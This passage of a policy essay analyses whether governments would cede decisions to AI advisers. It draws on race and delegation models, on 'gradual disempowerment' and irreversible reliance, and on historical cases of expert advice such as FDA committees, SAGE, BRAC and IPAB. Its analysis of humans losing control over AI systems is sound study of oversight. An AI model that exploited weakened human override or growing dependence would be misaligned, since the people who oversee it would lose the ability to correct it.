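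This result counts against inspections that reveal how capable each side's systems are. But inspectors would mainly be checking for restraint, and they could in principle confirm that people still make the decisions without revealing capability. The model also assumes that the race ends, after which nothing more can be won. That is reasonable for a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything), but it fits poorly with two finance ministries, whose competition never ends and where a ministry that is behind this year can catch up later.

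### Appointing an agent who acts differently from you

In these models, a state cedes decisions to AI because AI decides faster or better. Economists have found another reason to delegate, which applies even if the agent is no more competent than the person who appoints it. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) argued that company owners who care only about profit might pay managers to pursue something else, because a manager with different goals changes how competitors behave.

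Suppose two countries sell gas to the same customers, and each energy minister decides how much to pump. If both ministers aim for profit, each country earns 100. Now the first country hands the decision to an agent told to pursue sales as well as profit. The second country's minister knows this, expects the agent to pump a lot whatever she does, and cuts her own output to stop the price from collapsing. In a simple version of the model, the first country's profit rises to 112.5 and the second's falls to about 56. But the second country can appoint an aggressive agent too, and when both do so, each earns 72. As in the two-state game when r is low, each country gains by delegating, but both end up poorer than if neither had.

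Delegation can also leave both sides better off. If the countries sold slightly different products and competed on price, each would want an agent who cared less about sales and kept prices high, because the rival would respond by raising its own. Fershtman and Judd find that both firms then earn more, and their customers pay more, than if the managers maximised profit. Whether delegation turns into a damaging race depends on how the rival reacts. Each side wants an aggressive agent if aggression makes the rival back down, and a gentle one if the rival tends to match what it sees. The effect also fades as the number of competitors grows, so it should matter most between two or three large powers.

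An AI system could be a good agent of this kind, because a government can publish the system's instructions and leave it to follow them. But the advantage depends on the government not interfering. Fershtman and Judd assume that owners rarely alter a manager's contract and that the rival knows its terms. If the energy minister could overrule her agent whenever a price war became painful, her rival would wait for her to step in. The more power a government keeps to override its agent, the less it gains from appointing one, so it may have a strategic reason to weaken its own final control.

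Governments could also acquire an aggressive or a cautious agent without intending to. In one example from *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models handle strategic dilemmas, a defence minister asks whether to limit autonomous weapons or accelerate their development. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended accelerating and Claude Opus 4.5 recommended limits. One example is weak evidence of how either model behaves in general, but a minister who relied on one of them would also be adopting its strategy.

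### States that need their citizens less

The two-state game treats each state as a single player. *Gradual Disempowerment* considers what happens inside the state, and argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and carry out policy. States that wanted educated workers and willing armies had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. The people a state depends on can also resist its orders. Police may refuse to fire on a crowd, and an official may apply a harsh rule leniently.

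AI could weaken each of these ties. If AI systems did most of the work, governments would get most of their revenue from AI profits and would have less reason to invest in people. Automated surveillance and weapons would let a government keep order with fewer people who might disobey orders. The paper compares this future with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. Their governments tax citizens little and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, so they have less need to listen to anyone else.

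Even a well-meaning government has a motive to replace people with AI, since a state that relies on people for defence, economic planning or regulation may fall behind one that doesn't. The harm would be that voters lost control over ministers, even though ministers kept final control over the AI. The r in the two-state game would not capture this harm, because the AI systems might do everything that ministers asked.

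Votes seem to give citizens power even when a government depends less on them in other ways. Retired people supply few soldiers and little labour, yet politicians court them because they turn out at elections. Norway earned a great deal from oil and remained a democracy, though it had strong institutions before the oil. However, elections bind a government only because people enforce the result. A president who ignored a defeat today would need judges, police and civil servants to go along with it, and many would refuse. In an automated state, he would need fewer people to cooperate.

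This argument requires AI to replace most human work. *Gradual Disempowerment* notes that wages have made up around 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, which shows how far the economy would have to change. The paper also warns that taxing AI profits to pay citizens an income would prevent poverty but leave people dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes how reliance on AI could become irreversible. AI systems start with emails and administrative tasks, then take over whole projects and supply chains. Once they set the pace, people need more AI to keep up. Eventually, switching the systems off would destroy livelihoods, as switching off the power grid would. A government that disliked what its AI systems were doing would then still have the legal power to stop them but no acceptable way to use it.

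The passage gives a chain of reasoning for this but no data. It is also mainly about companies, which go bankrupt if they are less efficient than their competitors. States rarely disappear because of mediocre budgets, so competitive pressure on a finance ministry is probably weaker and slower than pressure on a firm.

### Why the pressure may be weaker than it looks

One reply is that governments will adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread the way electricity did. Factories took decades to reorganise around electricity after it was invented. On this view, the main limit is how quickly institutions change, and adoption is slowest in safety-critical work. Rendall and colleagues, who worry a great deal about an AI race, acknowledge that even brilliant ideas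 have to get through procurement and production before they reach everyday practice.

Slow adoption would change the payoffs in the two-state game. Suppose a state that cedes alone gets 3.2 instead of 4, because its ministries take years to use AI well, and the state that keeps human decision-making gets 2.5 instead of 0. A state then gains by ceding only if its rival keeps human decision-making and r is below 2 per cent. If the rival cedes, keeping human decision-making is better whatever the risk, since 2.5 is more than 2. These payoffs seem more realistic than the original ones for most budget decisions. The OECD's finding that AI in finance ministries still mostly assists people is consistent with this, although it describes an early stage.

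Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the 2013 race model, doubts that caution about delegating to AI would last. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he says that management is one of the most attractive places to use AI, because managers are expensive and their decisions matter. He says a law requiring humans to make certain decisions would leave a person to "rubber stamp" what the AI advisers proposed, and if the law did slow things down, the people losing money would press to change it. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, adds that once bolder organisations have shown that AI management works, a company might seem irresponsible for keeping its human chief executive. Both are talking mainly about businesses, and voters may be more attached to human ministers than shareholders are to human executives.

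Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that an organisation has its own reasons to control its AI, because a badly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be worth using. A government that handed its tax system to unreliable software would fall behind one that didn't. This argument is good for frequent errors, which are visible and harm whoever made the choice, but weaker for rare disasters. If r is 5 per cent, then in 19 cases out of 20 the state that ceded decisions to its AI never loses control, and others see only that it decided faster than its cautious neighbour. Their analysis also excludes military AI, where competitive pressure is probably greatest.

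The race may also be partly imaginary. Chin and colleagues warn that governments may bring AI into decisions about war because of threats that the companies selling the systems have exaggerated, and that talk of an "AI race" may be more rhetoric than reality. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, despite what American politicians say. In the two-state game, beliefs about the rival matter most when r is between 10 and 20 per cent. At 15 per cent, a government should keep human decision if it expects its rival to do so, and cede if it expects its rival to cede. A government that wrongly expects its rival to cede could therefore start a real race, because it would cede and the rival would then have reason to do the same.

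### When self-interest favours stopping

Some critics of an AI moratorium say that no state would observe one, because each would gain by cheating. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a model of two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. A racing state moves faster but accepts a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. A catastrophe harms both states, whichever one causes it. The paper sets the benefit of winning safely at 1 and measures the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale.

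In a winner-takes-all contest between two evenly matched states, where small advantages usually decide the result, the paper's formulas imply that racing is the only stable outcome if the harm from a catastrophe is below about 1.6 on the paper's scale. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, the states may both race or both pause, depending on whether they trust each other. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. If the result is twice as uncertain, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. They also fall if the loser shares some of the benefits.

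The model also has a case where only one state pauses. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of races in which both sides behaved alike. If the harm from a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it has little to gain by taking risks, while the state behind races because it has no other good chance of winning. Similarly, a country that is losing ground could have more reason than a leading country to gamble on ceding decisions to AI advisers.

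Rendall and colleagues conclude that conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people commonly assume, because governments and the public increasingly take the danger seriously. Their evidence is expert letters, opinion polls, summits and new safety institutes, mostly from 2023 to 2025. It shows that concern has grown, but not that any government now thinks losing control would be several times worse than losing the race. They also quote President Trump's recent slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence until people can show that it is safe, though anyone can check their mathematics.

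Two of the simplifications the paper lists matter a good deal here. First, each state chooses only once, though real governments could revise their choice as the technology developed. Second, each state is treated as one rational actor, though a ruling party has elections to win. If ceding decisions to AI brings quick gains and a danger that arrives years later, a government facing an election soon will give the danger less weight than the country should. Fudenberg and Koh's result about patience points in the same direction.

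A moratorium on building superintelligence would also be simpler to define than a limit on following AI advice. A state either runs a large training project or it doesn't, but a treaty could not easily specify how often a finance minister must disagree with her AI adviser.

### Handing over on purpose, and taking power back

A government might also cede decisions openly, by passing a law that gives an AI system authority over some area. It might expect events to move too fast for ministers, for example during a large cyberattack or a crisis caused by another state's AI. It might think the AI would negotiate better with rivals than its diplomats, or it might want to bind itself. Rendall and colleagues mention that very capable AI could help countries make binding commitments, which would create opportunities for both cooperation and coercion.

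In the two-state game, when r is 5 per cent, two states that both cede get 1.5 each. Each would get nearly 3 if a system that both trusted could enforce a promise to keep decisions in human hands. They would cede only the decision about when to punish a cheat. To trust the system, however, both governments would have to be able to inspect it. Nobody can reliably predict a modern AI model's behaviour by reading its code, because developers train models instead of writing out their rules.

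Unlike a slow drift, an open handover can be debated in parliament and given legal limits and an expiry date. But an expiry date is useful only if people can still do the work when it arrives. A rival, which makes it easier to hand over power, also makes it harder to take back. Suppose both states ceded when they believed r was 5 per cent, and then learn that it is 30. A state that stays as it is expects 2 − 3 = −1. If it alone goes back to having only humans decide, it gets 0 minus the cost of rebuilding the staff and skills it let go, so it will return only if rebuilding costs less than 1. If rebuilding costs 2, it will keep running a risk that it would never have accepted at the start. If the two states return together, each gets 3 minus the cost, so returning makes sense for any cost below 4.

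Keeping officials as reviewers would not be enough to hold rebuilding costs down. An analyst who checks the AI's draft budget practises judging a solution, but not working out the options, deciding which to tackle first or choosing between them when time is short. She also learned to judge budgets by preparing them, which her successor may never have done. The ministry might look as competent as ever from the outside, because its comments on the drafts would still be sensible. The loss would become apparent only when the ministry had to work without the AI.

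A ministry could guard against this by doing some of the work without AI. Each year it might choose one department at random, have its own staff write that department's budget from scratch, and compare the result with the AI's version. This would train the staff and show how much skill they still had. Like reviews ordered for practice, these exercises would look wasteful as long as the AI worked well, especially if a rival had stopped doing its own.

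## The historical record: expert advice that governments were free to refuse

Some experts who serve governments have the legal power to decide, as central bankers do when they set interest rates, but most can only recommend. In a few places both the advice and the decision are on record, and researchers have counted how often officials followed the advice. Their counts give a rough idea of how often officials override human advisers.

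### How often a regulator follows its advisers

The best-studied case is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug. When a decision is difficult, it can call a meeting of an advisory committee, made up mostly of outside doctors and scientists. The committee hears from the company and FDA staff, normally in public. It usually votes on a question such as whether the evidence supports approval, but the FDA does not have to follow the vote.

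Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, compared the committees' votes at all 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015 with what the FDA then did. The FDA followed the committee's advice 78 per cent of the time. In three-quarters of the other cases it was stricter than its advisers, for example by turning down a drug they had supported.

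Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, found that for prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021, the FDA's decisions matched its advisory committees' votes in 262 of 298 cases, or 88 per cent. In this study the FDA looks more lenient than its advisers. It approved 97 per cent of the new drugs that committees voted for, but also a third of those they voted against.

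Much of the disagreement about direction comes from how long the researchers gave the FDA to act. Zhang and colleagues allowed one year, whereas Daval and colleagues followed each drug until November 2022, and their figures for new drugs show what happened after the first year.

| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA had followed it after one year | FDA had followed it by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
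| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

After one year, the FDA had gone against 30 committee votes, and in 22 of those cases it had not yet approved a drug that the committee supported. By the later date it had approved most of those 22 drugs. Its decisions then differed from 25 votes, and in 20 of those cases it had approved a drug that the committee voted against.

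When the FDA approves a drug years after its advisers voted against it, it may not be refusing their advice, because new trial results may have arrived in the meantime. The median wait for approval was 700 days after a negative vote and 74 after a positive one. But the FDA rarely asked its advisers to look at the new evidence, and held repeat votes on only eight drugs. Genevieve Kanter, a public policy researcher quoted in *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says* (Craven, 2023), concludes that the FDA "appears to have been looking for reasons to approve drugs". If so, officials already wanted to approve the drugs and used the committees mainly to identify obstacles to approval.

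A high rate of agreement also doesn't prove that the advice changed anything. Daval and colleagues point out that advisers may persuade the FDA, may correctly guess what it was going to do anyway, or may owe their seats to officials who want a particular answer. The FDA has the means to influence the answer. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that half the voters at 88 meetings were temporary members, serving only for that meeting. The majority view among temporary members matched the FDA's later decision 88 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for permanent members, though a gap that small could be due to chance.

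### Asking less often, or asking someone else

A government can also avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. The FDA consulted committees on 55 per cent of the new drugs it approved in 2010 but only 6 per cent in 2021, according to figures cited in *Trump 2.0’s Health Policy Playbook* (Abrams, 2026). The report was written for the consumer group Public Citizen, which strongly opposes the current administration's health policies.

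The decline accelerated in 2025. Lawrence (2026), in *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*, counts 14 advisory meetings on all subjects that year, down from 38 in 2024. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* quotes George Tidmarsh, then the FDA's head of drug evaluation, as saying of meetings on individual drugs, "I don't think they're needed." No advisory committee considered a drug application for nine months after July 2025.

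The FDA also went against its advisers more often in 2025. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports a count by the investment bank Jefferies, in which the agency went against 3 of 7 votes that year, compared with 16 per cent between 2020 and 2024. Seven votes are too few to prove a change, because even if the true rate had stayed at 16 per cent, the agency would go against three or more of seven votes about 9 per cent of the time.

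Meanwhile, Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, held separate "expert panels" on subjects such as hormone therapy for menopause. FDA officials said that the law on advisory committees does not cover these panels, according to a scope note in the US Government Accountability Office's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). KFF Health News describes the members as handpicked scientists who shared Makary's views. Makary later said that the FDA's request to remove warnings from hormone products was "based on" the panel, according to RAPS's *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate*. Three officials told Lawrence that the White House now has to approve new members of the regular committees, a job that career staff used to do.

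In July 2026 an FDA panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides (short chains of amino acids) despite little evidence that they were safe or effective, as Fidler (2026) reported in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*. This was a victory for the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. In September the agency began a nationwide search for new committee members, so its use of committees may recover. But if politicians choose the advisers, a low override rate will be weak evidence that expertise influenced the decision.

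A government could do much the same with AI advisers by changing vendors or rewriting the system's instructions until it got answers it liked. Ministers who did that would clearly still be in charge, though they would get worse advice. The FDA could drop its committees so easily because its own scientists still reviewed each application. A finance ministry that had let its analysts go would have no one to fall back on if it dropped its AI advisers.

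### Advice that nobody refused and nobody used

American cities followed the evidence far less often than the FDA followed its committees. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 of them worked with the Behavioural Insights Team, which tests small changes in how governments write to people. In one trial, researchers compared how many people paid their overdue traffic fines after getting either the usual letter or a simpler one. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, later asked every department involved whether it still used the message it had tested. The cities had adopted it after 20 of 73 trials, or 27 per cent.

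The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a message. They adopted 30 per cent of the messages that had clearly worked, and 25 per cent both of those with a positive but inconclusive result and of those that had done worse than the alternative. Cities adopted 38 per cent of the third of messages with the largest effects and 17 per cent of the third with the smallest, but with so few trials this difference could be chance.

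Adoption depended much more on whether the city already sent a letter of that kind. Cities kept the new wording in 14 of the 21 cases where the trial had changed an existing message, but went on using only 6 of the 52 messages created for a trial. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organisational inertia, the tendency to carry on with existing routines. When a city already sends a letter, somebody has the job of sending it and only has to paste in better words, but a new letter needs somebody to set up a routine, and usually nobody does. The cities that failed to adopt a new message sent nothing at all, rather than something they preferred.

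Printing costs don't explain the gap, since it was just as large for online messages. Differences between well-run and badly run cities don't explain it either, since it also appeared within the same city. The researchers can't rule out hidden differences between the projects. When they asked city employees what would help, the employees ranked priority from their leaders near the top, and stronger evidence and reminders at the bottom. If the cities had adopted every message that worked, results such as the share of people paying on time would have risen by 2.7 percentage points on average, but the actual gain was about 0.9.

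Many governments that appear to resist expert advice may therefore just not get round to acting on it, and an AI adviser could remove that obstacle. If it drafted the new letter, scheduled it and added it to the mailing system, officials could adopt it with one click. Inertia might then favour the AI's drafts, because once they were part of the routine, somebody would have to make an effort to stop using them. So past neglect of evidence is a poor guide to how often officials would refuse an AI adviser that also does the paperwork.

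### Having to give reasons

Some governments may refuse a body's advice only if they publicly explain why, a rule known as "comply or explain". In the European Union, this rule applies to the advice of fiscal councils, independent bodies that check budget forecasts and whether governments keep to their limits on spending and debt.

It is hard to tell how well the duty to comply or explain works. The European Commission's *The capacity and tasks of independent fiscal institutions in the EU* (2025) describes the 31 councils that existed at the time but doesn't count how often governments followed their advice. In most member states, the duty has so far applied in practice only when a country has already broken a fiscal rule and has to correct its course. A revised directive extends it to the councils' other assessments. Member states had until the end of 2025 to write this into national law,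 but the EU IFI Network's *European Fiscal Monitor* (2026) found that only 11 of the 25 councils that rated their country's progress were satisfied with it.

According to the Commission, a legal duty doesn't guarantee a meaningful reply, while in Denmark and the Netherlands governments respond to their long-established councils by custom, even where no law requires it. In 2024 about a third of the councils appeared before their parliament at least four times, and a quarter were never invited. Most councils are small, with a median staff of 6.5, of whom about four are economists or lawyers. Even councils with a legal right to government data don't always get it complete or on time.

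A similar rule could require a minister who departed from an AI adviser's recommendation to publish her reasons. This would make overrides visible and discourage careless ones. It would also make refusing more work than agreeing, which could push her towards agreeing. And if she had the AI adviser write the reasons, they would no longer be evidence that anybody in the ministry had thought about the decision.

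### September 2020: the lockdown that came six weeks later

Britain's response to COVID-19 in September 2020 is an example of how a government refuses expert advice. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advised ministers during the pandemic, met on 21 September, when infections may have been doubling every seven days. *SAGE 58 minutes* (2020) lists five measures for ministers to consider introducing immediately: a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown, advice to work from home, a ban on visits between households, the closure of pubs, restaurants, gyms and hairdressers, and online teaching at universities.

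SAGE had high confidence that no single measure would be enough, and that faster and stricter action would prevent more deaths. But it called the evidence for individual measures "generally weak" and told ministers to weigh the economic harm, which government economists were still working out. The scientists advised on the health side of the decision and left the rest to politicians.

The next day the government advised people to work from home (Vice's *UK coronavirus restrictions likely to go further minister admits*), but it did not order a circuit-breaker. Downing Street defended its September measures, which included a 10pm closing time for pubs, as "robust but targeted and proportionate" (Inverness Courier's *Government ‘ignored scientists’ advice’ on lockdown last month*). On 12 October the prime minister, Boris Johnson, announced three tiers of local restrictions and rejected the "extreme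 route" of a full national lockdown (the BBC's *Covid*). At the same briefing his chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, said he wasn't confident that the basic measures in the top tier would be enough. The government published the SAGE minutes shortly afterwards, so the public learned about the advice three weeks after SAGE gave it. A four-week national lockdown began on 5 November.

Heather Hallett, the judge who chaired the public inquiry, thinks the refusal was a mistake. Her *Module 2 Report* finds that a circuit-breaker in September could have made the November lockdown shorter and less severe, and "might conceivably" have avoided it. Nobody can check this directly, and Johnson had some reason to doubt his advisers. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, admitted to the inquiry that scientists had been wrong in the spring to think they could control the size of the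 wave precisely, the BBC reported. Hallett also accepts that ministers often had no good option.

Refusing advice can reduce a government's control. Hallett says that by the first lockdown, in March 2020, the British governments had left themselves no other choice by acting too slowly. Ministers who wait for certainty may lose the chance to decide. Final control over an AI adviser has the same weakness in any fast-moving crisis, since the right to refuse is most useful to a government that can use it well and early.

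Hallett also criticises ministers for repeating that they were "following the science". The phrase gave the false impression that SAGE made the decisions, and some of its members suffered abuse and threats as a result. Ministers would find it even easier to shift responsibility onto an AI adviser, because it has no reputation to defend and can't complain to a public inquiry.

### 2009: dismissing the adviser

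The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs advises the British government on how to classify illegal drugs. In 2008 most of its members wanted cannabis to stay in class C, the least serious category, but the government moved it to class B, partly because the public was worried about strong cannabis and mental illness.

Nutt criticised this decision in a lecture at King's College London in July 2009, and the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies published an edited version in late October. Within days the home secretary, Alan Johnson, asked him to resign. "I cannot have public confusion between scientific advice and policy," he wrote, in a letter quoted by Times Higher Education's *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary*. In parliament he said that Nutt's role was to advise the government, not to criticise its policy, and the opposition's spokesman called Johnson's decision "the right one" (The Independent's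 *I lost confidence in drugs adviser, says Johnson*).

*Was Alan Johnson Right to Call for Professor Nutt's Resignation?* (2009), from the think tank Civitas, rejects the complaints that Nutt's dismissal suppressed free speech or would put scientists off advising governments. Nutt thought the line between advice and policy was less clear than the minister suggested. The Times printed his reply, which Media Awareness Project's *Home Secretary Sacks Chief Adviser for Saying Many Drugs Are Safer* reproduces. He wrote that advice and policy overlap, and that scientists who can't join the debate where they overlap contribute less to policy.

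Two members of the council resigned over the weekend after the dismissal, and those who remained told the home secretary that a majority had "serious concerns", as The Independent reported. On 10 November the Home Office met the council to work out better arrangements. The government kept cannabis in class B, but the dismissal damaged ministers' relations with scientists. An AI adviser wouldn't resign in protest or give a lecture, and the public would learn that ministers had overruled it only if someone published its recommendations.

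### When officials say no

Agreement among the experts is the best-supported reason why officials follow advice. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA departed more often from committees whose members were more divided. Still, the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021 after a near-unanimous vote against it. Officials can see from a divided vote that a question is hard, but a single AI adviser gives them no such warning unless its developers make it report its uncertainty reliably.

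It is plausible that politicians accept technical advice more readily than advice on moral questions, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal. In Times Higher Education's *Reefer madness*, a former government scientific adviser recalls that an expert group drove policy on the 2001 outbreak of foot-and-mouth, a disease of farm animals, and says he can't think of a case he was involved in where ministers rejected scientific advice. He contrasts this with cannabis. But he had set up the foot-and-mouth group himself, and the two cases differed in other ways, so they can't show that moral content made the difference. The FDA studies don't settle the question either. Zhang and colleagues found more departures from advice on safety questions than on approvals, while Daval and colleagues found that the FDA followed 88 per cent of votes on both.

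There is less evidence than one might expect that publicity makes governments follow expert advice. Zhang and colleagues found no link between media coverage and whether the FDA followed a committee. Nearly all these meetings are public, however, so the study can't show what officials would do with secret advice. In the British cases, publicity came after the decisions and affected the political consequences of the refusals. This gives some support to Carl Shulman's argument that ignoring an AI adviser would hurt politicians, but only if voters can see the advice.

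None of the counts measures who is harmed by following the advice. In September 2020 the harm from a lockdown would have been immediate, and SAGE warned that many measures would hit the poorest hardest. The deaths a lockdown would prevent were weeks away, and nobody could identify the people who would be saved. That may have made refusal easier. But the cities in the nudge trials ignored advice that cost almost nothing to follow, so low cost alone doesn't get advice adopted.

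### Why these rates may not carry over to AI

Human advisers are slow and there are few of them. FDA committees on prescription drugs met only 18 times in 2021, and in March 2026 an FDA official who wanted fewer meetings told reporters that they were "costly" and "slow". An AI adviser could advise on every application, or every line of a budget, within hours. A minister could no longer refuse advice by not asking for it, or by saying that it came too late.

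The FDA also asks for advice mostly on difficult cases, which makes its override rate higher than it would be across all its decisions. Suppose a ministry overrides 12 per cent of recommendations on 100 hard questions, the FDA's rate in the later study, and 1 per cent on 900 routine ones. Its overall override rate would be about 2 per cent, even though its officials were just as willing to reject advice on hard questions. A fall from 12 to 2 per cent after a ministry adopted an AI adviser could therefore simply mean that it had started asking about routine questions too.

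None of these studies recorded whether the advisers were right, so the counts can't show whether the FDA made better decisions by departing from their advice. They also can't show what officials do when an adviser has been right 99 times out of 100, because no human committee has had such a record.

Most of these cases also involved no rivalry between governments. Britain lost nothing to another country by moving cannabis to class B, and no city fell behind its neighbours by sending an old letter. The pandemic came closest, because anyone could compare England with Scotland, where Hallett finds that quick, strict local measures kept cases lower that autumn. The comparison did not make Boris Johnson change course in time, but he wasn't competing with Scotland. A government that watched a rival gain power by following its AI adviser would be under much more pressure.

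## The historical record: when governments bound themselves to experts

Governments sometimes expect that they will reject good advice for bad reasons, so they limit their own freedom to reject it. They have let experts' recommendations take effect unless politicians block them, or have let experts make the decision themselves. These arrangements are the closest precedents for ceding decisions to an AI adviser, and those that ended also show how a government can take power back.

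### Base closures: one list and a default

By the 1980s the United States had many military bases it did not need. The political scientist Kenneth Mayer gives examples in *The Limits of Delegation*, published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours small government. One is Fort Douglas, which the army built in 1862 to protect telegraph and stagecoach routes in Utah. By the 1980s it had shrunk to 1 per cent of its original size and lay mostly in the middle of a university campus, but Utah's members of Congress had kept it open. Most members agreed that some bases should close, but only in other members' districts.

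Members of Congress also distrusted the people who would choose which bases to close. In 1986 a Republican defence secretary offered to close three bases, all in the districts of leading Democrats. A 1977 law had already made closures slow and easy to challenge in court, and the Pentagon had given up trying to close major bases.

In 1988 Congress created a new procedure for closing military bases. Tilghman (2025) describes the steps in *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process*. The defence secretary recommended closures to an independent commission, which held public hearings, examined audited data and drew up one list. The president accepted or rejected the whole list. If he accepted it, Congress had 45 days to pass a law rejecting all of it. If Congress did not, the Pentagon had to begin the closures within two years and finish them within about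 six.

The default made closures much harder to stop. Without it, supporters of a closure need a majority in each house, and members can trade favours to protect each other's bases. Under the default, opponents need those majorities and the signature of a president who has already approved the list. If he vetoes their bill, they need two-thirds of each house, which is 290 of the 435 members in the House of Representatives. If a list hurt 40 districts, its opponents would have to win over 250 members whose own bases were safe, and they couldn't offer to amend the list in return. Members from the affected districts could still protest loudly, and one from San Antonio described his speech as a "primal scream", but according to Mayer, bills to reject a list usually lost by at least seven to one.

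Five rounds of base closures took place, in 1988, 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005, and on average each cut the Pentagon's infrastructure by 5 per cent of its value. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, found that the rounds had cost $64.5 billion by 2020, about 50 per cent more than the commissions had estimated. It also doubted that the Pentagon's estimate of $12 billion in annual savings was still valid.

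Congress ceded the choice of which bases to close only for a set number of rounds. A 1988 law authorised the first round and a 1990 law the next three, after which the Pentagon needed Congress's permission for more. In 1995 the White House announced that it would keep most of the jobs at two large bases on the list by handing the work to private contractors. Many members thought this had corrupted the process, and Congress refused the next two rounds the Pentagon asked for. It allowed one in 2005, then declined every request in the budgets for 2013 to 2018, and the Pentagon has not asked since. Stopping was easy because no service depended on the commissions, and the only result was that the country kept paying for some bases it didn't need.

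### The Medicare board that never met

In 2010 Congress used a similar default for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. The Affordable Care Act created an Independent Payment Advisory Board of 15 experts. Brookings' *The Independent Payment Advisory Board* (2011) compared it to the law that set up the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because in both cases legislators chose not to meddle in matters they were badly equipped to manage.

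The Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)* (2017) explains how the board would have worked. Each year, Medicare's chief actuary would compare the expected growth in spending per patient with a target. If growth exceeded the target, the board had to propose cuts that would save a set amount. The health secretary had to carry them out unless Congress passed a law replacing them. The replacement had to save at least as much, unless three-fifths of the Senate agreed to waive that condition. If the board produced no plan, the secretary had to write one.

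The board never had a member. The immediate reason is that spending grew too slowly to trigger it. In 2017 the actuary expected growth of about 2.2 per cent a year over five years, against a target of about 2.9 per cent. But slow growth doesn't explain why President Obama nominated nobody, even after official projections in 2015 and 2016 showed the board being triggered in 2017. It also doesn't explain why Congress abolished the board in February 2018, when the actuary expected the process for making cuts to start for the first time in 2021.

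Politics explains more of why the board's members were never appointed. Cost and Herzberg's *Failure to Launch* (2017), written for the free-market Mercatus Center, argues that members of Congress had the same reasons not to appoint the board as not to cut Medicare themselves. Doctors, hospitals and retired people would notice any cuts and organise against them, while the taxpayers who gained would hardly notice. Republican senators also had little reason to confirm the board's members, because it could reduce payments to doctors and insurers but could not do what conservatives preferred, which was to raise patients' premiums or share of the costs. Oberlander's *Technocratic Dreams, Political Realities* (2017) adds that some Democrats who supported the rest of the law disliked giving up Congress's powers, and that Republicans called the board a "death panel".

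More than 650 organisations asked Congress to abolish the Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB), according to AJMC's *Goodbye, IPAB* (2018). The House had already voted to do so by 307 to 111 (Porter, 2018). Yet when the law creating IPAB passed, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation, expected the board to save only $15.5 billion between 2015 and 2019, or about 0.4 per cent of Medicare's spending.

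The law was designed to make the default hard to escape. It allowed one special resolution to end the default, with wording fixed in advance, which members had to introduce by 1 February 2017. From 2013, the House voted at the start of each new Congress not to apply the special rules for the board's proposals. Congress later ignored the special resolution and repealed the board in an ordinary budget bill, which it could do because a legislature's limits on itself last only as long as most of its members support them.

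A 1997 Medicare formula had already set a default without any experts, cutting doctors' fees automatically when spending grew too fast. After a cut of 4.8 per cent in 2002, Congress restored the money in one temporary law after another until it abolished the formula in 2015. So the default alone can't explain why the base closures went through. Mayer argues that delegation suits problems where people agree on the goal and disagree only about who bears the cost. Surplus bases fit that description, but Medicare didn't, because the parties disagreed about what the programme should become. Base closures also hurt a few districts once, whereas cuts to Medicare would have hurt some voters in every district, perhaps year after year.

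### Why governments give away interest rates

Central banks are the most durable case of delegation to experts. The economic argument for their independence starts with a government's temptation to raise inflation before an election. Employers and unions agree wages based on the prices they expect, so if prices rise by more, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people. But employers and unions anticipate this and build higher inflation into wages, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem in 1977.

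Kenneth Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed that the government appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does, though not infinitely more. In a simple version of his model, the government wants output to be 2 per cent higher than the economy can sustain, and it dislikes a point of inflation as much as a point of output below its target. Shocks such as a change in the oil price typically move output up or down by 2 per cent.

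| Who sets interest rates | Average inflation | Output lost after typical bad luck | Cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government | 2% | 1% | 6.0 |
| A banker who minds inflation three times as much | 0.7% | 1.5% | 2.9 |
| A banker who minds only inflation | 0% | 2% | 4.0 |

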